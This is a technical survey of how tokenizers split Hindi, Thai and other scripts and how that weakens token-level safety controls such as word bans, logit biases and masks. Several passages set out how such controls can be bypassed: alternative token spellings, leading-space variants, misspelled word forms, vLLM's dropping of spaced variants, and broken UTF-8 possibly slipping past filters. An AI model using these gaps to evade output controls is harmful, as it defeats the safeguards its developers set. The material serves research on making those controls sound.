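# Tokenization across writing systems and its effect on token-level safety controls in language models

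## How text becomes tokens and where safety controls act

A large language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed list called the vocabulary. One token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a single byte. A separate program, the tokenizer, converts characters into a sequence of tokens for the model and converts the model's output tokens back into characters. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compares nine public tokenizers with vocabularies of between 68,096 and 262,144 tokens.

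Many safety methods for language models work on single tokens. They forbid some tokens, make others more likely, or judge the output after each new token. In English, a common word is often one token, so the effect of such a method is easy to see. In Hindi or Thai, a word may take several tokens, and a letter may take two or three. When a word is split this way, a method can't block it by blocking a single token.

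### From characters to bytes

The Hindi sentence विद्यालय में पढाई होती है। (roughly, "There is teaching at the school.") appears as an example in *Separate Before You Compress* (2026), a paper on syllable-based tokenizers. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, a vowel that follows a consonant usually appears as a mark attached to that consonant. Unicode, the standard catalogue of the world's characters, lists each mark as a separate character, so विद्यालय (*vidyālaya*, "school") has eight characters. The whole Hindi sentence has 26 characters, including spaces, and its English translation has 32.

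Computers store characters as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255 that programmers usually write as two hexadecimal digits. UTF-8, the encoding used by almost all web pages, gives each character one to four bytes. The first byte determines how many bytes the character uses (Moon, Oba and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Perplexity*). In binary, it starts with 0 for a one-byte character, 110 for two bytes, 1110 for three and 11110 for four. Every later byte starts with 10.

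An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, while a Devanagari character takes three. For example, the bytes for न (*na*) are E0 A4 A8. The English sentence is therefore 32 bytes and the Hindi one is 70, although the Hindi sentence has fewer characters.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) describes byte-pair encoding (BPE) as the de facto standard tokenization method. BPE starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a training corpus into a new token, adding each one to the vocabulary until it is full.

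Suppose a corpus contains "at" five times, "that" four times and "the" three times. The first four rounds go like this:

| Round | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + t | 9 | at |
| 2 | t + h | 7 | th |
| 3 | th + at | 4 | that |
| 4 | th + e | 3 | the |

If the corpus also contains the letter न once, its three UTF-8 bytes form the pairs E0 + A4 and A4 + A8, each with a count of one. After four rounds of merging, the three English words are therefore single tokens, while न is still three tokens. Real vocabularies are built in the same way, so a script that is rare in the training corpus gets few merges, and its characters remain split into tokens of one UTF-8 byte each.

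To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them. Most tokenizers first cut the text into chunks, usually at spaces, and no merge can cross a cut. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) points out that the rule in GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) treats Devanagari vowel signs as non-letters and splits words at them. That rule cuts विद्यालय into seven chunks, so the word would take at least seven tokens no matter how much Hindi the training corpus contained.

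The number of tokens in a word thus depends at least as much on the tokenizer as on the word. For the Brahmic scripts of South Asia, which include Devanagari, *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of vocabulary. Vocabularies with no merges for a script use three or more tokens per character, those that contain pieces of words use roughly two to three tokens per word, and those that contain common words whole use one or two per word. At these rates, the five-word Hindi sentence could take about 70 tokens or about ten. The English sentence takes seven tokens, including one for the full stop, in a vocabulary that contains each of its words whole.

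OpenAI's tokenizers have come to encode Hindi in fewer tokens. Arimbur and colleagues found that cl100k_base, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, produces about one token per Devanagari character. At that rate, the Hindi sentence would be about 26 tokens long. Hindi takes 4.78 times as many tokens as English with cl100k_base, but 1.57 times as many with its successor, o200k_base, which OpenAI's tokenizer library assigns to GPT-5.

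### Tokens that hold part of a character

In UTF-8, characters from the same script tend to begin with the same bytes. Every basic Devanagari consonant takes three bytes and starts with E0 A4, so this pair is at least as frequent in Hindi text as any one letter that contains it. BPE merges frequent byte pairs regardless of character boundaries, so it normally creates the token E0 A4 before it completes any of those letters.

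Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, use अग्निमीळे, the opening of the *Rigveda*, as an example of a tokenizer splitting characters across tokens. The tokenizer cl100k_base turns its nine characters into twelve tokens. It splits the first letter, अ, into two tokens, one with the bytes E0 A4 and the other with the byte 85. The fifth token contains the whole vowel-cancelling sign and the first two bytes of न, and the last byte of न is a separate token.

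*BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025) reports an extreme case, a byte-based Thai tokenizer in which 42,831 of the 64,000 tokens mix full and partial characters. This happened because a few early merges joined common characters to the two bytes that begin many Thai characters, and later merges built on those tokens.

The tokenizers covered here fall into two broad families. A byte-level tokenizer allows a token to start or end at any byte. OpenAI's models since GPT-2, the Qwen models and Llama 3 use byte-level tokenizers. A byte-fallback tokenizer requires every ordinary token to consist of complete characters and keeps a separate set of single-byte tokens for characters outside the vocabulary. Llama 1 and 2 and Gemma 1 to 3 use byte-fallback tokenizers.

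Both designs can produce broken text. Firestone and colleagues proved that any vocabulary containing a token that is not valid UTF-8 can generate invalid sequences. Byte fallback has such tokens too. A model can in principle emit any token at any step, so it can produce half a character followed by a space. Software usually displays an invalid sequence as a replacement character (�).

A model has to learn from examples which bytes may follow which. Moon and colleagues trained a small model (355 million parameters) on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its overall text prediction levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens of training, but the validity of its UTF-8 levelled off only after 4.2 billion. When given only the first two bytes of a character, the trained model scored 96.2% for common characters and 87.0% for characters it had never seen, on a measure that gives partial credit for unfinished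 characters. Commercial models are much larger and train on far more text, so these rates do not apply to them. Moon and colleagues also suggest that broken sequences might slip past safety filters, but they did not test this.

Software around the model can fail even when the model's output is valid. If a program decodes the first five tokens of अग्निमीळे separately from the other seven and then joins the results, it loses the न, because the split falls between that letter's bytes. Several widely used programs for running language models had this bug when they streamed text to users. SynCode, a tool that forces output to follow a grammar, used to check characters. In a test that asked for a single emoji, the old version crashed on all 100 prompts. Firestone and colleagues rebuilt it to check bytes, and the new version never crashed and gave the right emoji 62% of the time.

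### One string, many token sequences

A BPE tokenizer always produces the same token sequence for a given string, and this sequence is called the string's canonical tokenization. Other sequences from the same vocabulary also decode to that string.

In GPT-2, the canonical tokenization of "aaaa" is a single token, but "a", "aa" and "aaa" are also tokens, so the string has eight valid tokenizations in all, including "aaa" + "a" and "aa" + "aa" (Geng, Gambhir and colleagues, 2024, *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism*). The short string "Hello, world" has 78, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the text (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025, *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*).

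The order of the merges determines which sequence is canonical. If a tokenizer has learned to join a + a, then aa + a, then a + b, then b + b, it encodes "aaabb" as aaa, bb. If the middle two merges are swapped, it encodes the same string as aa, ab, b. The canonical sequence need not be the shortest. GPT-2 encodes the invented word "Thinging" as T, hing, ing, although the two tokens Th, inging would also spell it.

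A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, and two strings that look almost identical to a person can lead to very different tokens. GPT-2 continues "In the kingdom of the blind, the" with the token " one", which includes the leading space, at a probability of 0.98. If the prompt ends with a space, the model would have to use the token "one" without the space, which has a probability of 0.0000005.

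### From scores to a sampled token

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program then samples: it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, or simply takes the likeliest, and appends it to the text.

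A logit bias is a number b that a developer adds to a token's logit before the softmax. It multiplies the token's odds, p / (1 − p), by exp(b). A mask is a bias of minus infinity, which makes the token impossible. Suppose the text so far is "There is teaching at the", and suppose for simplicity that the vocabulary has only four tokens:

| Token | Logit | Probability | With a bias of −2 on " school" | With " school" masked |
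|---|---|---|---|---|
| school | 3 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0 |
| college | 2 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| temple | 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| moment | 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The probability taken from " school" goes to the other tokens in proportion to their previous probabilities, so " college" remains about 2.7 times as likely as " temple".

In Hindi, masking one token may block many unrelated words. A word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it, so masking the first token blocks the whole word. If the tokenizer splits the first letter of विद्यालय ("school") after its second byte, as cl100k_base splits अ, the model begins the word with the token E0 A4. Masking E0 A4 blocks विद्यालय and every other word that starts with the same token.

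Softmax gives every unmasked token some probability because the exponential function is never zero, so every noncanonical sequence also gets some probability. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) set the probability of those sequences to zero and rescale the rest. This reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the true distribution of text and the model by exactly −log Z, where Z is the probability that the unaltered model produces a canonical sequence. The exact calculation would require summing over infinitely many continuations. A faster method masks tokens one step at a time, but it is only an approximation because each mask is applied without accounting for where the remaining tokens lead. Masks used for safety have the same limitation.

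### Where a safety control can act

Developers can intervene at four points:

- **Input:** a filter checks or changes the prompt before the model reads it.
- **Logits:** a bias, mask, penalty, second model or watermark changes the scores before sampling.
- **Internal activations:** an added vector shifts the numbers that the model computes on the way from input tokens to logits.
- **Output stream:** a classifier reads the tokens as they appear and can stop the text.

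Controls on logits and activations are decoding-time controls: they act while the model generates and need no retraining.

Many of these methods assume that a token is a meaningful unit, something close to a word. This is roughly true for English, where Shravan measured 1.23 tokens per word on o200k_base, but much less so for Hindi. *MorphTok* (2025), a paper on tokenizing Indian languages, gives the example of खुलता (*khultā*, "opens"), which consists of the verb root खुल and the ending ता. BPE splits it into खु, which means nothing here, and लता, the word for a climbing plant. A control that acted on the second token would act on the wrong word.

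Arimbur and colleagues compared where tokenizers cut Hindi and Marathi words with word lists that mark the boundaries between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. At most 35% of the cuts inside words fell on a morpheme boundary for any tokenizer they tested, even for those built for Indian languages. A lower token count therefore does not by itself make tokens meaningful.

Researchers have had few chances to notice this because most of them test safety methods in English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and excluded 28% as unrelated to safety. They covered only conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which they considered most likely to have linguistically diverse work, so research published elsewhere may well be less diverse. English-only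 papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared in about a tenth as many papers as English.

Developers' reports show a similar gap. Yong and colleagues found that 20 of 24 top-ranking models with published system reports supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Among the English-only papers, 50.6% did not name the language they studied. A reader of such a paper would have to look up the datasets to learn that a control had been studied only on English text, in which most words are a single token.

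## How unevenly tokenizers split different scripts

### Fertility and token premium

Two numbers describe how finely a tokenizer splits a language. Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. The token premium is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number of tokens in its English version. If T is the number of tokens and W the number of words, then for a language L

fertility(L) = T(L) / W(L)

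premium(L) = T(L) / T(English)

The Hindi sentence about the school has five words and would take about 26 tokens with cl100k_base, so its fertility is 26 / 5 = 5.2. The English sentence has six words and seven tokens, which gives a fertility of about 1.2. The premium for Hindi is 26 / 7, or about 3.7. It is smaller than the ratio of the two fertilities (about 4.5) because the Hindi sentence has fewer words.

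Token counts from a single sentence can be misleading. With o200k_base, Marathi takes 82% more tokens than English over 2,009 sentences, but one Marathi example given by Arimbur and colleagues, मी आज बाजारात जात आहे ("I am going to the market today"), takes six tokens, one fewer than the English. Audits therefore count tokens over a parallel corpus, a text with matching translations in many languages. The most common choice is FLORES-200, which has about 2,000 sentences in some 200 languages.

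The premium is a text's token count divided by the same tokenizer's count for the English version, so a tokenizer that splits every language finely can still have an ordinary premium. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, compared seven tokenizers on NTREX-128, a parallel corpus of news. The tokenizer of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models had a French premium of 1.45, the median of the seven, but it split the English text into about 84,000 tokens, while the others produced 52,000 to 54,000.

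Unknown characters can distort the premium too. Some older tokenizers replace anything outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, so a language they can't represent seems to have a low premium. Churchill and Skiena (2026) report in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* that Shan, a language of Myanmar, takes 19 times as many tokens as English with GPT-2's tokenizer but less than half as many as English with multilingual BERT's, an older Google model. Unknown tokens probably explain the lower figure.

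### Languages without spaces between words

Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese don't put spaces between words. Splitting text on spaces would treat a whole Thai clause as one word, so fertility would mostly measure clause length. In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) leave fertility undefined for these languages and count tokens per 100 characters instead. This works for comparing two tokenizers on the same Thai text, but not for comparing Thai with Chinese, because Chinese needs only about a third as many characters as English for the same content.

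In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) avoid fertility (tokens per word) even for languages with spaces, because linguists have no agreed definition of a word. English writes "ice cream" with a space although it behaves like one word, and Eastern Canadian Inuktitut has a single word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". Arnett and colleagues also reject bytes per token, because languages need different numbers of bytes for the same content. They use the corpus token count, which is the total number of tokens in a parallel text. A language's premium is its count divided by the English count.

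### From the first audits to 2026

Two studies in 2023 showed how large the differences were. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues ran FLORES-200 through cl100k_base. Portuguese came closest to English, needing 1.48 times as many tokens for the same text, and Shan was furthest away, at 15.05 times. One Shan word for "you", made up of a consonant and three marks, takes nine tokens, while the English word takes one.

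*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that languages with their own script, such as Telugu and Georgian, took up to five times as many tokens as languages in Latin script. The paper also compared token counts with the amount of text per language in CC100, a public web corpus that stood in for OpenAI's unpublished training data. Latin-script languages with little text in the corpus tended to take fewer tokens than better-represented languages in other scripts.

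Since then, OpenAI's change from cl100k_base to o200k_base has reduced most premiums. The figures below come from two audits. Arimbur and colleagues used FLORES-200 to test 25 combinations of Indian language and script. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) tested seven tokenizers from 2023 and 2024 on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR) in 31 languages.

| Language (script) | Corpus | cl100k_base | o200k_base |
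|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic (Arabic) | UDHR | 2.72 | 1.19 |
| Russian (Cyrillic) | UDHR | 2.61 | 1.37 |
| Bengali (Bengali) | FLORES-200 | 5.90 | 1.72 |
| Marathi (Devanagari) | FLORES-200 | 5.04 | 1.82 |
| Tamil (Tamil) | FLORES-200 | 7.63 | 1.98 |
| Yoruba (Latin) | UDHR | 4.63 | 3.14 |
| Odia (Odia) | FLORES-200 | 12.48 | 5.01 |
| Amharic (Ethiopic) | UDHR | 9.99 | 6.76 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | FLORES-200 | 12.76 | 13.72 |

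Arabic and Russian are now fairly close to English, while Santali does slightly worse than before. A better result for Santali is possible, since Sarvam-30B, a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI, has a premium of 1.81 for it and at most 2.50 for every Indian language in the audit.

Other developers have also narrowed the gap. Chaudhary (2026), in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, measured Nepali on FLORES-200 with 24 tokenizers. The premium fell from 4.42 in Qwen3 to 2.20 in Qwen3.5, and from 2.58 in Llama 3 to 1.83 in Llama 4. Some recent models still use an old vocabulary. DeepSeek-V4 uses the same vocabulary as DeepSeek-V3, which gives Hindi a premium of 2.81. Current Mistral models use Tekken, which Serval found needs 14.32 times as many tokens for Khmer as for English. The figure for Google's Gemma 3 is 2.43.

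In Câmara's audit, Vietnamese has a premium of 3.56 with o200k_base but only 1.47 with Qwen2.5. The higher number is probably an artefact of how the text was encoded. In Unicode, a letter such as ế can be a single character or an "e" followed by two separate accent marks. Qwen's tokenizer first combines the marks with their letter, and o200k_base doesn't, so the Vietnamese file probably contained separate marks. If so, two texts that look identical can differ more than twofold in token count.

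*The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured fertility, the number of tokens per word, for 25 languages on SIB-200, a corpus of parallel sentences sorted by topic. Averaged over six tokenizers, fertility was 1.23 for English, 1.46 for Spanish, 2.25 for Polish, 2.66 for Ukrainian, 2.99 for Finnish and 3.09 for Greek. Grammar explains part of the difference. Finnish often expresses in one word what English expresses in several, so its fertility overstates its premium. Greek fertility varied most between tokenizers, from 2.29 with Llama 4 Maverick to 5.73 with Qwen3.

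The same language can take more or fewer tokens depending on its script. Churchill and Skiena found that Tamasheq, a Berber language of the Sahara, had a much lower premium in Latin letters than in its native Tifinagh script. Arimbur and colleagues compared text in 12 South Asian languages in its native script with the same text in Latin letters. With cl100k_base, the Latin version took 25% to 53% as many tokens as the native version. With o200k_base, the two versions were within about 10% of each other for most of these languages, and with Sarvam-30B the Latin version usually took more tokens.

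A language can have a high premium even when its script is well supported. With o200k_base, Bengali has a premium of 1.72, and Meitei, written in the same script, has a premium of 3.07. Mizo, an Indian language written in Latin letters, has a premium between about 1.8 and 2.1 with every tokenizer in the audit.

### Vocabulary shares and bytes

The most obvious cause is the number of vocabulary entries each language gets. Frequency in the training corpus may also have little to do with frequency in everyday use. Petrov and colleagues point out that GPT-2's vocabulary has a token for ゼウス, the Japanese name of the god Zeus, while 言, the common character for "say", takes three tokens.

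Serval tested the effect directly by training tokenizers with 50,000 tokens on 48 MB of French and English text from the European Parliament, changing only the share of French. The French premium fell from about 1.8 with no French in the training text to 1.17 with 25% French. Going from 25% to 75% reduced the number of French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8%. So a modest share brings most of the benefit, at least for French, which shares an alphabet and many letter sequences with English.

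A large vocabulary does little for a language if too few of the tokens in it cover that language. Ovcharov gives the example of відповідальність, the Ukrainian word for "responsibility". Llama 3.3 splits it into four tokens and DeepSeek-V3 into eight, although both have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens. Qwen3 splits it into nine, even though its vocabulary is larger, at about 151,000.

Another cause is UTF-8 itself. Petrov and colleagues counted characters, bytes and cl100k_base tokens in FLORES-200, each relative to English:

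| Language | Characters | UTF-8 bytes | cl100k_base tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.34 | 0.93 | 1.91 |
| Japanese | 0.44 | 1.27 | 2.30 |
| Arabic | 0.88 | 1.60 | 3.04 |
| Bulgarian | 1.04 | 1.89 | 2.64 |
| Burmese | 1.24 | 3.51 | 11.70 |
| Shan | 1.42 | 3.94 | 15.05 |

Chinese characters take three bytes each, but Chinese needs so few that it is slightly shorter than English in bytes. Shan needs more characters than English, and its letters and marks take three bytes each. A tokenizer that used one token per byte would therefore still give Shan a premium of 3.94.

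The rest of the premium comes from merges. It is the product of two ratios:

premium(L) = [bytes(L) / bytes(English)] × [bytes per token(English) / bytes per token(L)]

Shan text has 3.94 times as many bytes as English, and cl100k_base uses about 3.8 times as many tokens per byte for Shan (15.05 / 3.94). For Bulgarian, the tokens-per-byte ratio to English is only 1.4.

### Rules that cut text before merging

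Tokenizers usually split text at spaces, so a language with many short words gets more splits than one with few long words. Arnett and colleagues found that the proportion of spaces in a text explained about 16% of the variation in token counts between languages. When they trained tokenizers that could merge across spaces, token counts fell on average, and the differences between languages shrank but did not disappear.

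The GPT-2 rule that splits विद्यालय at its vowel signs also splits words in other abugidas, scripts such as Tamil, Thai and Khmer that write vowels as marks on consonants. Because the rule groups only letters together, it cuts the Nepali word नेपाली (*nepālī*, "Nepali"), which has three letters and three vowel signs, into six pieces.

Regmi and colleagues derived a lower limit from this. Every piece becomes at least one token, so a text cannot have fewer tokens than pieces. For Nepali, the limit is 4.67 tokens per word under the letters-only rule and 1.14 under a rule that keeps marks inside words. They trained two tokenizers that differed only in this rule, and these produced 4.78 and 1.58 tokens per word, respectively.

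When Regmi and colleagues raised the Nepali share of the tokenizer's training corpus from 5% to 95%, fertility fell only from 4.84 to 4.76 under the letters-only rule, but from 1.97 to 1.47 under the other rule. A developer who saw only the first result might conclude that Nepali needs still more data, as Regmi and colleagues first assumed.

The letters-only rule increased the number of pieces in all 17 abugida languages that Regmi and colleagues examined, by a factor of 1.47 in Tibetan to 9.02 in Thai. It had no effect on Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese text. Modern Arabic and Hebrew mostly leave out their vowel marks, so the rule has little effect on them, but a sample sentence with the marks restored broke into more than six times as many pieces in each language. Of the 1,345 popular text-generation models on Hugging Face that the researchers could classify, 63.3% used the letters-only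 rule. GPT-4o, Llama 4 and Qwen3.5 use rules that keep marks with their letters.

Chaudhary separated this rule from the effect of the vocabulary by writing the Nepali premium as a product of three factors. For Llama 3, they are roughly

0.79 × 2.77 × 1.18 = 2.58

The first factor is what the premium would be if each Nepali piece were a single token under a rule that keeps marks inside words. The second measures the extra cuts at vowel signs, and the third is the average number of tokens per piece. Llama 3 has nearly all the merges that its rule allows, so most of its excess comes from the cuts. DeepSeek-V3's rule keeps marks inside words, but its vocabulary has few Nepali merges, so it uses 3.71 tokens per piece and has a higher premium, 2.97.

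In Nepali text, 55% of the tokens Llama 3 produces begin with a vowel sign or another combining mark, which never begins a well-formed Devanagari syllable. The figure is still 26% with o200k_base, because BPE splits inside words.

### Tokenizers trained alike still differ

In a multilingual tokenizer, languages share the limited space in one vocabulary. Arnett and colleagues avoided this by training about 7,000 monolingual tokenizers covering 97 languages, each on 300 MB of text. When they compared tokenizers with the same vocabulary size, the number of tokens needed for FLORES-200 still varied widely between languages, and English was among the lowest.

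They first suspected that the high token counts came from the training texts, whose quality and subject matter vary between languages. For seven languages with especially high counts, they trained new tokenizers on translations paired with English, but the counts fell by only about 1%. In 2023, Ahia and colleagues had similarly trained tokenizers on parallel text in many scripts and could not make the counts equal at any vocabulary size up to 50,000.

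Giving every language a larger vocabulary reduced all the token counts but did not significantly narrow the spread between languages. Giving each language its own vocabulary size, chosen to reach the same token count, reduced the variance by about 85%. Some languages need more vocabulary entries than others, so equal shares of a multilingual vocabulary would not produce equal premiums. Even with these changes, the number of bytes per character and the relative length of the translations affected token counts. Arnett and colleagues trained no language models, so their results concern text length and not how well a model handles a language.

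### Scripts that fall to byte tokens

To find out how often tokenizers fall back on single bytes, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, ran 540 MB of public text in 33 languages through the tokenizers of three Chinese open-weight models. They counted byte tokens with values of 128 or more, which appear only when a tokenizer splits a character. The table gives these as a percentage of all tokens in web text:

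| Language | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.033 |
| Hindi | 0.12 | 4.76 | 8.41 |
| Chinese | 0.44 | 0.79 | 2.16 |
| Thai | 0.063 | 13.4 | 0.29 |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 17.6 | 46.0 |
| Burmese | 6.42 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Khmer | 12.2 | 50.3 | 96.0 |
| Lao | 16.5 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Amharic | 45.1 | 88.3 | 88.7 |

How often Thai text is split into byte tokens depends heavily on the tokenizer's vocabulary. Byte tokens are common with MiniMax's tokenizer and rare with the other two tokenizers. In Chinese, most byte tokens come from rare characters, and in Korean, most come from syllables outside the vocabulary.

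These percentages understate how often tokenizers split characters, because they leave out tokens that hold two bytes of a three-byte character. With MiniMax, 63% of the tokens in the Lao text are single bytes and the average token is 1.39 bytes, so the other tokens average about two bytes, which is less than one Lao character.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how often these byte tokens appear in training data. Because developers don't publish their training corpora, the team combined the measured percentages with several assumed mixtures of languages, code and mathematics. For Qwen3.8, byte tokens from split characters came to 0.15% to 0.27% of all training tokens under the mainstream mixtures, and 0.66% if a tenth of the corpus came from 22 less common languages. Alibaba has not disclosed the size of Qwen3.8's corpus. If it matched the 36 trillion tokens reported for Qwen3, the median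 byte token of this kind would have appeared about 680 million times.

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model, provided a check. Training usually changes an embedding's length, so the embedding of a token that never appeared in training keeps roughly its initial length. In all four models examined, 13 byte tokens still had embeddings of that length, and these were exactly the tokens for the 13 byte values that can't occur in valid UTF-8. All the other byte tokens from 128 upwards looked like frequently used tokens. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8, the two estimates of frequency agreed to within a factor of four.

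So the individual byte tokens are common in training data, but text in a particular script isn't necessarily common, because many scripts share the same bytes. The second byte of every basic Khmer letter, for example, is 9E or 9F, and both values also occur in rare Chinese characters, Korean syllables and emoji. A model's training data can therefore contain each byte of a Khmer letter many times but rarely contain the sequence that encodes the letter.

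## Banned words, logit bias and repetition penalties

A word ban is the simplest control on tokens. A developer lists the words a model must not produce, the tokenizer converts each entry into tokens, and the program that runs the model masks some of those tokens. The program can mask a single-token entry at every step. If an entry takes several tokens, the amount of other text the ban blocks depends on which token the program masks and when.

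### How software handles a word of several tokens

vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, masks the last token. At each step, its word-ban code compares the most recent tokens of the output with all the tokens of the entry except the last. If they match exactly, it masks the entry's last token for that step.

Transformers, a library for running open models, applies biases in the same way. According to Hugging Face's *用于生成的工具* ("Tools for generation"), a bias on a one-token entry always applies, while a bias on a longer entry applies only when the next token could complete it. The page recommends also biasing the beginning of a long entry so the bias takes effect earlier.

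Some hosted models offer only a fixed bias for each token. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, write this as a vector δ with one number for every entry in the vocabulary. The program adds it to the logits z at every step:

p = softmax(z + δ)

The logit bias vector is the same in every context, so it can reproduce an ideal correction exactly only if each token always needs the same correction, apart from a constant added to all logits, which doesn't change the probabilities. A ban on a one-token word nearly meets this condition, because the token is unwanted everywhere. For a word with the tokens a, b and c, the ideal ban would make c impossible after a and b but leave it unaffected elsewhere, which a fixed vector can't do.

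Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the loss from using a fixed vector grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so other things being equal, it doubles for a text that takes four times as many tokens. Their experiments covered mathematics and reasoning, so they don't show how a fixed bias performs as a safety control.

### A worked example

Suppose a model starts a banned word with token a at a probability of 0.10, continues with b at 0.5 and finishes with c at 0.4. The whole word then has a probability of 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02. Other text that starts with a has a probability of 0.08. The table shows what happens under four controls:

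| Control | Banned word | Other text starting with a |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Mask a | 0 | 0 |
| Mask c after a, b | 0 | 0.10 |
| Bias of −2 on c after a, b | 0.0041 | 0.0959 |
| Bias of −2 on each of a, b and c | 0.00015 | 0.0147 |

Masking a removes the banned word, but also removes harmless text with a total probability of 0.08. Masking c removes only the banned word, but by then the model has already produced a and b and has to continue them with something else, which may be another word or a misspelling.

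A bias of −2 would reduce the probability of a one-token word from 0.02 to 0.0028, about a seventh of its original value. The same bias on each of the three tokens reduces the word's probability to less than a hundredth of its original value. The biases add up to −6, so on a logarithmic scale they can reduce the probability by up to three times as much as a single bias. Here the factor is about 2.5, because b and c were fairly likely to begin with. A developer who set the same bias for every token of an English word and its three-token Hindi translation would suppress the Hindi word much more strongly, and would also suppress other words that use its tokens.

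Even a mask that blocks only the banned word distorts the probabilities of the remaining texts. A perfect ban would remove every text containing the word and rescale the others. The prefix a, b would then have a probability of 0.03 / 0.98, or about 0.031. With a mask on c, the prefix keeps its probability of 0.05, because the model samples a and b as if c were still available. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) call such masks "myopic" for this reason in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*.

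Ahmed and colleagues measured the effect of banning a list of slurs and swear words in Meta's Llama 3 8B. An automatic classifier scored several continuations of each prompt in RealToxicityPrompts, an English test set of almost 100,000 prompts. Without a ban, 14.3% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. The word ban reduced this to 12.5%, so in English, where many words are single tokens, it prevented only about one in eight of the toxic cases. The researchers reduced the figure to 11.0% with a method that considers the whole text. This method samples a complete output, looks for similar outputs without banned words, and chooses among them according to their probability under the model. The reductions were larger for toxic prompts, where the rate was 38.3% without a ban, 32.4% with the word ban and 28.0% with the whole-text method.

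### Spellings that a ban misses

Most vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space. In an example from Hugging Face, a small Qwen model continues the prompt "The full name of Donald is Donald" with "John Trump Sr." A bias of −10 on "Trump" doesn't change the output, because the model uses the token " Trump" in the middle of a sentence. With the same bias on " Trump", the model writes "John Harper".

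vLLM tokenizes each banned word both ways, but it keeps the version with a space only if that version starts with a different token and has the same number of tokens. This avoids a redundant entry when the space is a token of its own. But suppose a vocabulary has " temple" as one token and splits "temple" into "tem" and "ple". The two versions then have different lengths, so the program discards the one with the space, and the ban misses the word in the middle of a sentence. Typing a space before the word in the list doesn't help, because the code removes it.

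In languages written without spaces, such as Thai and Chinese, a tokenizer can merge the end of one word with the beginning of the next, so a word in running text may have different tokens from the same word in a ban list. For example, the tokenizer described earlier encodes "ab" on its own as a single token, but encodes "aaabb" as aaa, bb. A ban on "ab" would mask the single token, but the model could still use aaa and bb to write "aaabb", which contains "ab".

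A string can also have noncanonical tokenizations, which are token sequences the tokenizer itself would not produce for it. If a program masks " school", the model may still be able to spell the word with " sch" and "ool". Models rarely choose such sequences, but the mask makes them more likely by removing the canonical one. Ahmed and colleagues convert each candidate output back to its canonical tokenization before checking it, so their method catches every way to build the word from tokens in the vocabulary. A ban can also miss a word containing a letter with more than one Unicode encoding, such as the Vietnamese ế, unless the tokenizer converts the encodings to one form.

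Whether a token ban covers a word's inflected forms depends on how the tokenizer splits them. A ban on the token " school" has no effect on " schools" if the plural has its own token. In Hindi, a ban that masks the last token of विद्यालय ("school") also blocks longer forms, such as the plural विद्यालयों, if the tokenizer splits the shared part in the same way. Such a ban also blocks unrelated words that start with the same tokens. In a vocabulary of single bytes, a ban on "mess" would block "message".

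Word lists can include inflected forms, but models can still output variants that aren't listed. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which models replaced banned words with slightly different spellings and closely related word forms.

Another option is to ban every token related to a word's stem. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tried this with 194 Italian cards from Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. For each forbidden word, their program masked every token that began with the word's stem and every token that matched the beginning of the stem. On average, it masked 469 of the vocabulary's 262,145 tokens per card.

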